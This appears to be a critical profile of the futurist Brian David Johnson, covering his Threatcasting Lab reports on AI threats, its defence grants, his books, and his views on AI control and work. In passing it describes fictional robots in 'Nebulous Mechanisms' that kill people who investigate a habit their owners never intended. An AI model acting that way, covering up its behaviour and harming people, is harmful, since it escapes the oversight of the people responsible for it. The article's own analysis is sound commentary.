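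The 2017 workshop produced 22 futures. Johnson, Vanatta and colleagues (2017), in *The New Dogs of War*, drew three main threats from them.

They were most worried about surveillance and coercion. A blackmailer could use AI to cheaply combine a person's medical records, location, social media and security footage. The blackmailer would not need to start with a victim, because the AI could search all the employees of a bank, and their families, for someone with a secret.

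The "AI weapons factory" is a problem for inspectors because a laboratory developing AI weapons could look just like one making a computer game, whereas a munitions plant needs a building and raw materials. In the story illustrating this, an American technology millionaire moves his research team to a small, energy-rich country that has offered to fund an AI to end climate change. The researchers do not realise that they are building weapons for the country's government.

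They used "careless destabilization" to mean the harm that AI could do to jobs, public trust and the economy if people kept documenting the risks without changing course. An enemy could exploit the disorder but would not have to cause it.

The recommendations vary a lot in quality, but some are specific enough to use. The group advised companies to limit any one person's control over data, protect whistleblowers so that they are less vulnerable to blackmail, and consider "kill switches" that temporarily disable an AI. It advised ports that rely on AI to use separate systems to inspect and receive goods, with spot checks by people. It suggested that governments explore a register of the hardware that runs AI, a duty to report approaches from anyone who wants to use AI for harm, and an international body to prevent the weaponisation of AI. Its advice to individuals, such as trusting their gut,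 was much vaguer.

The group wanted international control of AI weapons, but it also warned that a country or company that achieved "true" AI even a week before the United States would gain a significant advantage. A government that believed this warning would have a strong reason to avoid the controls, and the group did not resolve this conflict.

Harriet's own story has a similar problem. In the report's version, other AIs have also been watching her, know she is at risk and may be able to save her, so her rescue depends on even more surveillance. The article's solution is a safe place to report blackmail, which doesn't require more surveillance.

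### Work for the government

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which protects the United States against weapons of mass destruction, commissioned a study of digital weapons. In ASU News' *Looking for trouble in all the right places*, Johnson argued that an adversary wants an advantage and may get it by causing disorder instead of killing people. He called this a weapon of mass destabilisation, and said that people who feared a "digital Pearl Harbor" were thinking about the wrong kind of attack. In one scenario, someone hacks an automated food system in a country that relies on deliveries and has few grocery shops left. The main advice to the agency was to work with companies and universities, since it could not deal with such attacks alone.

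Johnson said that the agency "really liked" the report. According to ASU News, the lab also did classified work, so its public reports are only part of what it produced.

Grant records give a firmer picture of who paid. Arizona State University's *Cyber Threatcasting* puts the partnership with the Army Cyber Institute at $268,034, from June 2019 to October 2021. The lab also received $250,000 from the Defense Department for the SECUREAmerica Institute, a programme to strengthen American manufacturing, according to Arizona State University's *Threatcasting Lab Scope of Work for SECUREAmerica Institute*. The Arizona Board of Regents lists Johnson as principal investigator on these projects:

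| Project | Sponsor | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Digital disruption in a cashless economy run by algorithms | US Army research command | September 2020 to August 2021 |
| SECUREAmerica Institute | Defense Department | August 2021 to December 2024 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | ASU Research Enterprise | December 2021 to December 2022 |
| Microtargeting, or aiming messages at particular individuals | US Military Academy | May 2022 to May 2023 |
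| Strategic foresight for the US cybersecurity agency CISA | Defense Department | November 2022 to September 2023 |

In March 2026 the same listing showed eight grants for Johnson, all finished, and there is no sign of a newer one. The Threatcasting Lab still had a website in August 2026 where people could join its mailing list, but the end of the recorded grants suggests that the lab is less active than it was. The listing might omit classified contracts and Johnson's private consulting.

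### Has it worked?

The 2016 report's scenario, in which attackers use refrigerators to smuggle a dirty bomb into New York in 2025, did not happen. But in October 2016, two months after the workshop, attackers used hijacked cameras and other household devices to knock major websites offline. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware crippled the shipping company Maersk and disrupted its terminals, including one in New Jersey. These attacks support Johnson's general argument about insecure devices and automated logistics. They are weaker evidence for the threatcasting method, because security researchers had been warning about both risks for years.

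Some of the flags have also appeared. The United States left the Trans-Pacific Partnership trade agreement in January 2017, and that December its communications regulator repealed the net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. Johnson defined a flag as an event that nobody can undo, but the regulator voted to restore the rules in 2024, and a court struck them down in January 2025. He also listed the abolition of the European Union's privacy laws, but the EU brought in much stricter ones in 2018. The list, which included a global recession, was so broad that some of it was almost certain to come true.

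It is harder to find a recommendation that changed government policy. The workshop called for minimum security standards for technology, and in 2020 Congress passed a law setting them for connected devices bought by the federal government. But senators first introduced that bill in 2017, in response to attacks like the one on websites in October 2016, and there is no evidence that they got the idea from West Point.

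Threatcasting had a clearer effect on the organisations that took part. Johnson and Vanatta report that the Army Cyber Institute based some of its research programme on the results. Cisco turned the refrigerator attack into a story called "Two Days After Tuesday" for a summit with Citi, GE, Intel and other large companies. The companies immediately funded four of the five ideas that came out of the summit. This is good evidence that a story can get executives to spend money, but it doesn't show that the resulting products made anyone safer.

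Johnson's favourite evidence is an anecdote. In the textbook, he runs into Rhett Hernandez, a retired general and the first head of Army Cyber Command, at the West Point library. Hernandez excitedly tells him that something from the workshop has just been in the news and adds, "We have a plan." Johnson told Lindsay what is very probably the same story, except that the general phoned him. Neither version identifies the event or the plan, so nobody else can check whether the preparation helped.

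The most thorough academic study is Brown's doctoral dissertation, *Thinking Like a Futurist* (2021). He interviewed futurists trained in threatcasting and compared two ways of analysing workshop material. For a project on cyberspace and weapons of mass destruction, he let the themes emerge from the stories, and for one on extremism he started with a hypothesis. He concluded that the most important finding is often something missing from the stories. That conclusion is useful for analysts, but the dissertation does not show whether threatcasting prevents threats or identifies them better than other methods do. Brown asks how it helps futurists "assuming it works as advertised". He was also close to his subject, since Johnson sat on his committee, the Army Cyber Institute sponsored his studies and his colleagues at the lab helped with the research.

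Independent criticism is scarce, but a columnist's reaction in IT Business Edge's *Threatcasting 2026* points to one danger. After reading *A Widening Attack Plain*, the columnist first concluded that many people would not live to see 2027. Johnson insists that he does not make predictions, but a vivid story can feel like one. People often judge a detailed story to be more likely than a simple one, even though every added detail makes it less likely. Johnson and Vanatta see the vividness as an advantage because it persuades managers to spend money on distant risks, but it could just as easily persuade them to spend it on the wrong ones.

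Practitioners can fairly reply to anyone who simply counts the disasters that came true that others may have been prevented. If a bank gives its Harriet somewhere safe to report the man on the train, the market never crashes and no one writes about it. Johnson similarly tells his students that getting it right means making sure an organisation has what it needs, rather than correctly predicting what will happen. But the absence of a disaster is not evidence of success, because the threat might never have happened anyway. The lab could at least have checked whether the Army met its goals for 2020 and 2024. Johnson wrote in the first report that the process would allow him and his colleagues to monitor the success of their recommendations, but they do not seem to have published the results.

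## Books for general readers, views on AI and present posts, 2016 to 2026

The Threatcasting Lab wrote for soldiers and officials, but Johnson also wrote for general readers. His later books include a novel for teenagers, a self-help book and a guide to AI for children.

### Wizards, grass and tidy bedrooms

*WaR: Wizards and Robots* (2018) is a time-travel adventure that Johnson created with the musician will.i.am. According to the trade magazine The Bookseller, they first conceived it as a comic book and then developed it with the young-adult writer Tom Becker. They visited the places in the story and built their own robot. They hoped to show teenagers why it matters to understand science and technology, including the dangers.

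In 2052, sixteen-year-old Ada lives in Florida with a small robot called Kipp. Her mother is a finalist in a competition to build a robot that surpasses human intelligence. A teenage wizard wakes in a Croatian cave after nearly 600 years and overhears his father's plan to stop the rise of the "mechanical men". In 3019, a research robot inside the damaged Christ the Redeemer statue in Rio searches human history for a way to defeat the aliens who are destroying Earth.

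In *WaR*, a review for the Australian bookshop Readings, Solomon recommended the novel for children aged 11 and over and found the time travel easy to follow. According to the preface, there is real science and technology behind everything in the book, but Solomon was disappointed to find so little of it. This lack would be a serious fault in a science fiction prototype, but an adventure story can work without real science.

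*The Future You* (2020) applies futurecasting, the method Johnson used at Intel, to one person's life. He had noticed that people kept asking him about their own futures. The chief executive of a manufacturing company once spent an hour or two alone with him in a baseball stadium suite and could have asked about anything, but asked only about his own children.

In The Art of Manliness' *A Futurist's Guide to Building the Life You Want*, a podcast interview from the pandemic, Johnson explained that readers first describe the future they want in enough detail to know what an ordinary Thursday would be like. "Rich" is too vague, so he asks people whether they mean yacht rich or mansion rich. Anyone who knows only what they want to avoid can start there and work out the opposite. One of his examples is Maddox, a biologist who wanted a traditional house in Boston with a yard for his children.

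Readers then look for three "future forces": people, tools and experts. The people are family, friends or colleagues who will question the story and later ask about progress. Tools can be anything from an app to a community group, and the experts are people who have already reached a similar future. Johnson told Maddox to talk to his family, study property listings and try out the neighbourhood by having coffee there or renting somewhere for a weekend.

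The last step is backcasting. The reader picks a halfway point, then a point partway to that, and then one or two things to do on Monday that cost nothing and take little time. If the goal is a house, halfway might be a certain level of savings, and Monday's task could be a web search.

Maddox discovered that he hated grass, and Johnson counts this as a success because Maddox could have found out after buying a house with a huge yard. Dividing a distant goal into steps is familiar self-help advice, but trying out a future for a weekend before paying for it is a good and more distinctive idea.

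Johnson's other evidence is weaker. A man in Silicon Valley decided he wanted to be mansion rich and later texted that he was, but he had made some investments, so nobody can tell what the exercise contributed. Johnson also mentions research from 2020 in which organisations that thought like futurists adapted to the pandemic three or four months before their competitors. He does not name the study, and it concerned organisations rather than individuals.

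Johnson tells readers to get rid of "toxic" people who call their plans dumb. This is odd advice from someone who asks a plan's biggest supporter to list all the ways it could fail. He welcomes disagreement, so he probably has ridicule in mind, but a discouraged reader may struggle to tell ridicule from disagreement.

Johnson delivered the manuscript of *The Future You* just before the pandemic, and its seventh chapter deals with war, disease and other crises. He told Tech Arena that some readers started with that chapter and then went back to the first. In a 2021 review for ASU's College of Global Futures, a friend and colleague admitted to being biased and said they don't normally buy self-help books, but praised this one for not preaching.

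The children's book *What You Need to Know About AI* went on sale on 28 March 2024. BookTrust recommends it for ages 9 to 11 and gives its definition of AI as "software that learns by example". This short definition describes machine learning well but leaves out older AI programs that followed rules people had written. Johnson covers the history of computers and uses of AI such as studying the oceans, scouting for sports teams and saving energy at home. Hachette UK says the book answers whether AI will take over the world and whether it will tidy bedrooms. The bookselling site bkmrk also assures children in its blurb that AI will not replace human creativity or imagination, a surprisingly firm prediction given that Johnson says he doesn't make predictions.

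Johnson told Tech Arena in early 2023 that he was finishing another book, *The New Dogs of War*, about commercial technologies that people turn into weapons. The book shares its title with his lab's 2017 report on AI. He expected it to appear later that year, but the list of his books accompanying his May 2026 podcast interview does not include it.

He has also written regularly for *Successful Farming* and for *IEEE Computer*, the IEEE Computer Society's magazine for computing professionals. His *IEEE Computer* column, "Science Fiction Prototyping", began in about early 2013 and ended in December 2016 with "So Long, and Thanks for All the Robots". By June 2017 he was writing for the magazine again under the heading "The Future Today". He was still the "Farm Futurist" at *Successful Farming* in early 2023.

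### Sentient tools and machines of evil

In January 2016 Johnson told ASU News that his only fear was that people would build machines without putting their humanity into them, and so end up "creating machines of evil". He had come to think of evil as a failure to understand the consequences of what one is doing. He also thought people could design machines as their "better angels", without hubris and other human flaws.

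That June, IEEE Computer published his article "Science Fiction and the Coming Age of Sentient Tools". Johnson defined the phrase in an undated piece for the consulting firm Frost & Sullivan, *Sentient tools are the next stage of intelligent, aware, and social machines*. A sentient tool can think, and is aware of its surroundings and of the person using it. It has four components:

- situational awareness, from its own sensors and from networked ones
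- intelligence, to learn and make sense of what it senses
- social awareness, to understand who it is working with
- communication, by voice, pictures, sound or touch

"Sentient" is a misleading word for such a tool. It usually means able to feel, and Johnson's own definition of sentience mentions deriving "feeling or meaning" from experience. But he then keeps only meaning, and says that the tool's awareness is not comparable to human consciousness. The tool does a specific task "under the control of humans". Today's AI models fit the part of his description about conversation well, but a single model can do a huge range of tasks.

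In *Sentient Tools and the Future of Work* (IEEE Computer Society, 2017), Johnson argued that believing in only one type of AI was too limiting because people work and collaborate in different ways.

He was less consistent about how the tools would affect jobs. He defined them as working alongside people without completely replacing them. Frost & Sullivan (2017) attributed this to the tools not being complex enough to mimic human consciousness. But a machine doesn't need consciousness to replace a worker, as the power loom showed. Johnson (2018) opened *Our Sentient Future* by telling readers that they were about to lose their jobs to a robot. He added that they would be fine if they thought like a futurist, and cited Studebaker, a carriage maker that moved into cars.

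In the interview *Brian David Johnson on Futurecasting, Threatcasting, and Building Our Children’s Robots* (2017), Johnson said that adults had always treated robots as slaves for dirty, dangerous and dull work, but the children he worked with wanted robots that would sing, dance or play Lego with them. He expected this to have a huge effect on his futurecasting about robots. The children's view fits the sociable robots of his 21st Century Robot project, but it is hard to reconcile with his later insistence that AI is just a tool.

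### "Just software"

By early 2023 ChatGPT had made AI a subject of everyday conversation, and Johnson was trying to calm people down. He told Tech Arena that AI is "just software" and that within ten years it would be part of all other software and largely disappear from view. Nobody advertises a lamp as powered by electricity, and he expected the label "AI-powered" to disappear too. AI was still prominent in late 2026, but the period he gave doesn't end until 2033.

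He also argued that industrial work, for example on assembly lines, had turned people into machines, and that AI could free them from this. If a machine could take your job, he said, "your job probably sucked because you were a robot". He saw how people would value human labour as the larger question.

In his interviews and talks, Johnson repeatedly asks for humans "in the loop", meaning that people are involved in what an automated system does. The ANU School of Cybernetics' *Think Like A Futurist* (October 2024) describes an Australian talk in which he made the same case. He also asks organisations what they are optimising for. He put that question to guests including the writers Douglas Rushkoff and Bruce Sterling in *Dark Possibilities and Grim Realities* (ASU Center for Science and the Imagination), an episode of a podcast he hosted.

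According to the notes to The Evolution Partners' May 2026 podcast *AI, Threats and Human Agency with Brian David Johnson*, Johnson holds that AI is software and that humans remain responsible for what happens. He argues that an organisation that pursues efficiency alone becomes fragile and easier to attack, which extends a warning about automated systems from his first West Point workshop. He also wants leaders to ask what they should never automate. His early threatcasting reports suggest some candidates, such as the last human backup for a critical system and spot checks at ports.

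### Control, alignment and regulation

In these interviews and articles, Johnson hardly discusses loss of control, the possibility that people could no longer stop or correct an AI system. He told the Art of Manliness podcast that people ask him all the time when robots will take over humanity. He offered to answer, but added that he was not really that type of futurist, and the host moved on. He warns mostly about threats from people. In 2017 he described terrorists, governments or activist hackers taking over automated systems by corrupting their data.

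In his fiction, the robots of "Nebulous Mechanisms" have a habit that the mine's owners never intended, and they kill people who pry into it. The plot of *WaR* includes a contest to build a robot smarter than any human.

Johnson does not discuss alignment by name, but his hope for machines as "better angels" is much like the aim of alignment research, which is to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He does not explain how engineers would put humanity into a machine or check that they had succeeded.

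Johnson has said more about regulation, but he neither backed nor opposed any particular AI law in these interviews. When ASU News complained in 2016 that governments block innovation, he replied that using technology to solve problems would "lower the bar", which the interviewer took to mean less oversight. In 2023 he said that any hammer good enough to build a house can also break a skull, and that laws, culture and norms stop people using it that way. He wanted discussions of AI to cover who has the power to use it and whom they use it on. The hammer comparison fits with rules for users, but the controls his lab proposed in 2017 went further.

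### Who gets to decide

"Technology doesn't get to decide," Johnson told ASU News in 2016. He was talking about phones and televisions, which a family can switch off.

Automated systems are a harder case. In Johnson's own refrigerator story from West Point, the supply-chain AI, rather than anyone at the company, decides in the ordinary sense of the word to send the trucks for milk and delay the scanner parts.

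Johnson's best reply is in an undated interview with The Creative Process, where he objected to news stories that treat AI as if it had sprung out of the earth and started walking around. "These are people. These are companies," he said. In the refrigerator story, people chose to make the AI maximise profits and gave it control of the trucks, so Johnson's question about what people are optimising for suits that case well.

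His claim therefore holds up well as a view of who is responsible, but it poorly describes systems that act without a person approving each step. This matters because someone who believes tools never decide anything has little reason to check what the tools are doing.

### Travel agents and accountants

Johnson's view of work is more hopeful than his evidence supports. He told Tech Arena that travel agents displaced by the internet had moved on to other things. But he did not say how many found new work or what it paid, so the example does not show they ended up better off.

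Johnson could fairly reply that he never promised a painless change. He said in 2023 that he had no general answer, because the effects would differ between people and industries. In *The Future You* he describes a young woman whose mother feared that computers would replace accountants. The daughter had already done her research and planned to help build the software that would replace them. This was a good plan for her, but automating accountancy will probably need far fewer people than practising it does. People who lose dull jobs may also badly miss the wages, even if they don't miss the work.

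### Posts in 2026

In May 2026, Johnson was still director of the Threatcasting Lab and a senior fellow at Phaedrus, a private company. Both posts appear in the notes for the Evolution Partners episode, which the podcast directory CastFox dates to 17 May. This is the latest dated confirmation of any of his posts.

The sources for his other posts are older or undated. A speakers' agency biography, probably from 2024 or later because it lists the children's book, describes him as an analyst and senior fellow at Phaedrus, a professor in ASU's School for the Future of Innovation in Society, and futurist in residence at ASU's Center for Science and the Imagination. "Professor" may be short for professor of practice, the title he received in 2016 and the one used in the Information Professionals Association's *BDJ on Threatcasting*. Hachette UK's undated author page adds ASU's Global Futures Laboratory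 and his private practice, which advises governments, militaries, companies, non-profits and start-ups. He also described the practice to Tech Arena in early 2023.

Arizona State University still lists Johnson as a futurist and fellow at Frost & Sullivan, a post he held by May 2017. His speakers' agency biography lists Phaedrus instead, and an undated RSA Conference biography mentions neither company. The Frost & Sullivan fellowship has probably ended, which would mean the university's profile is out of date.
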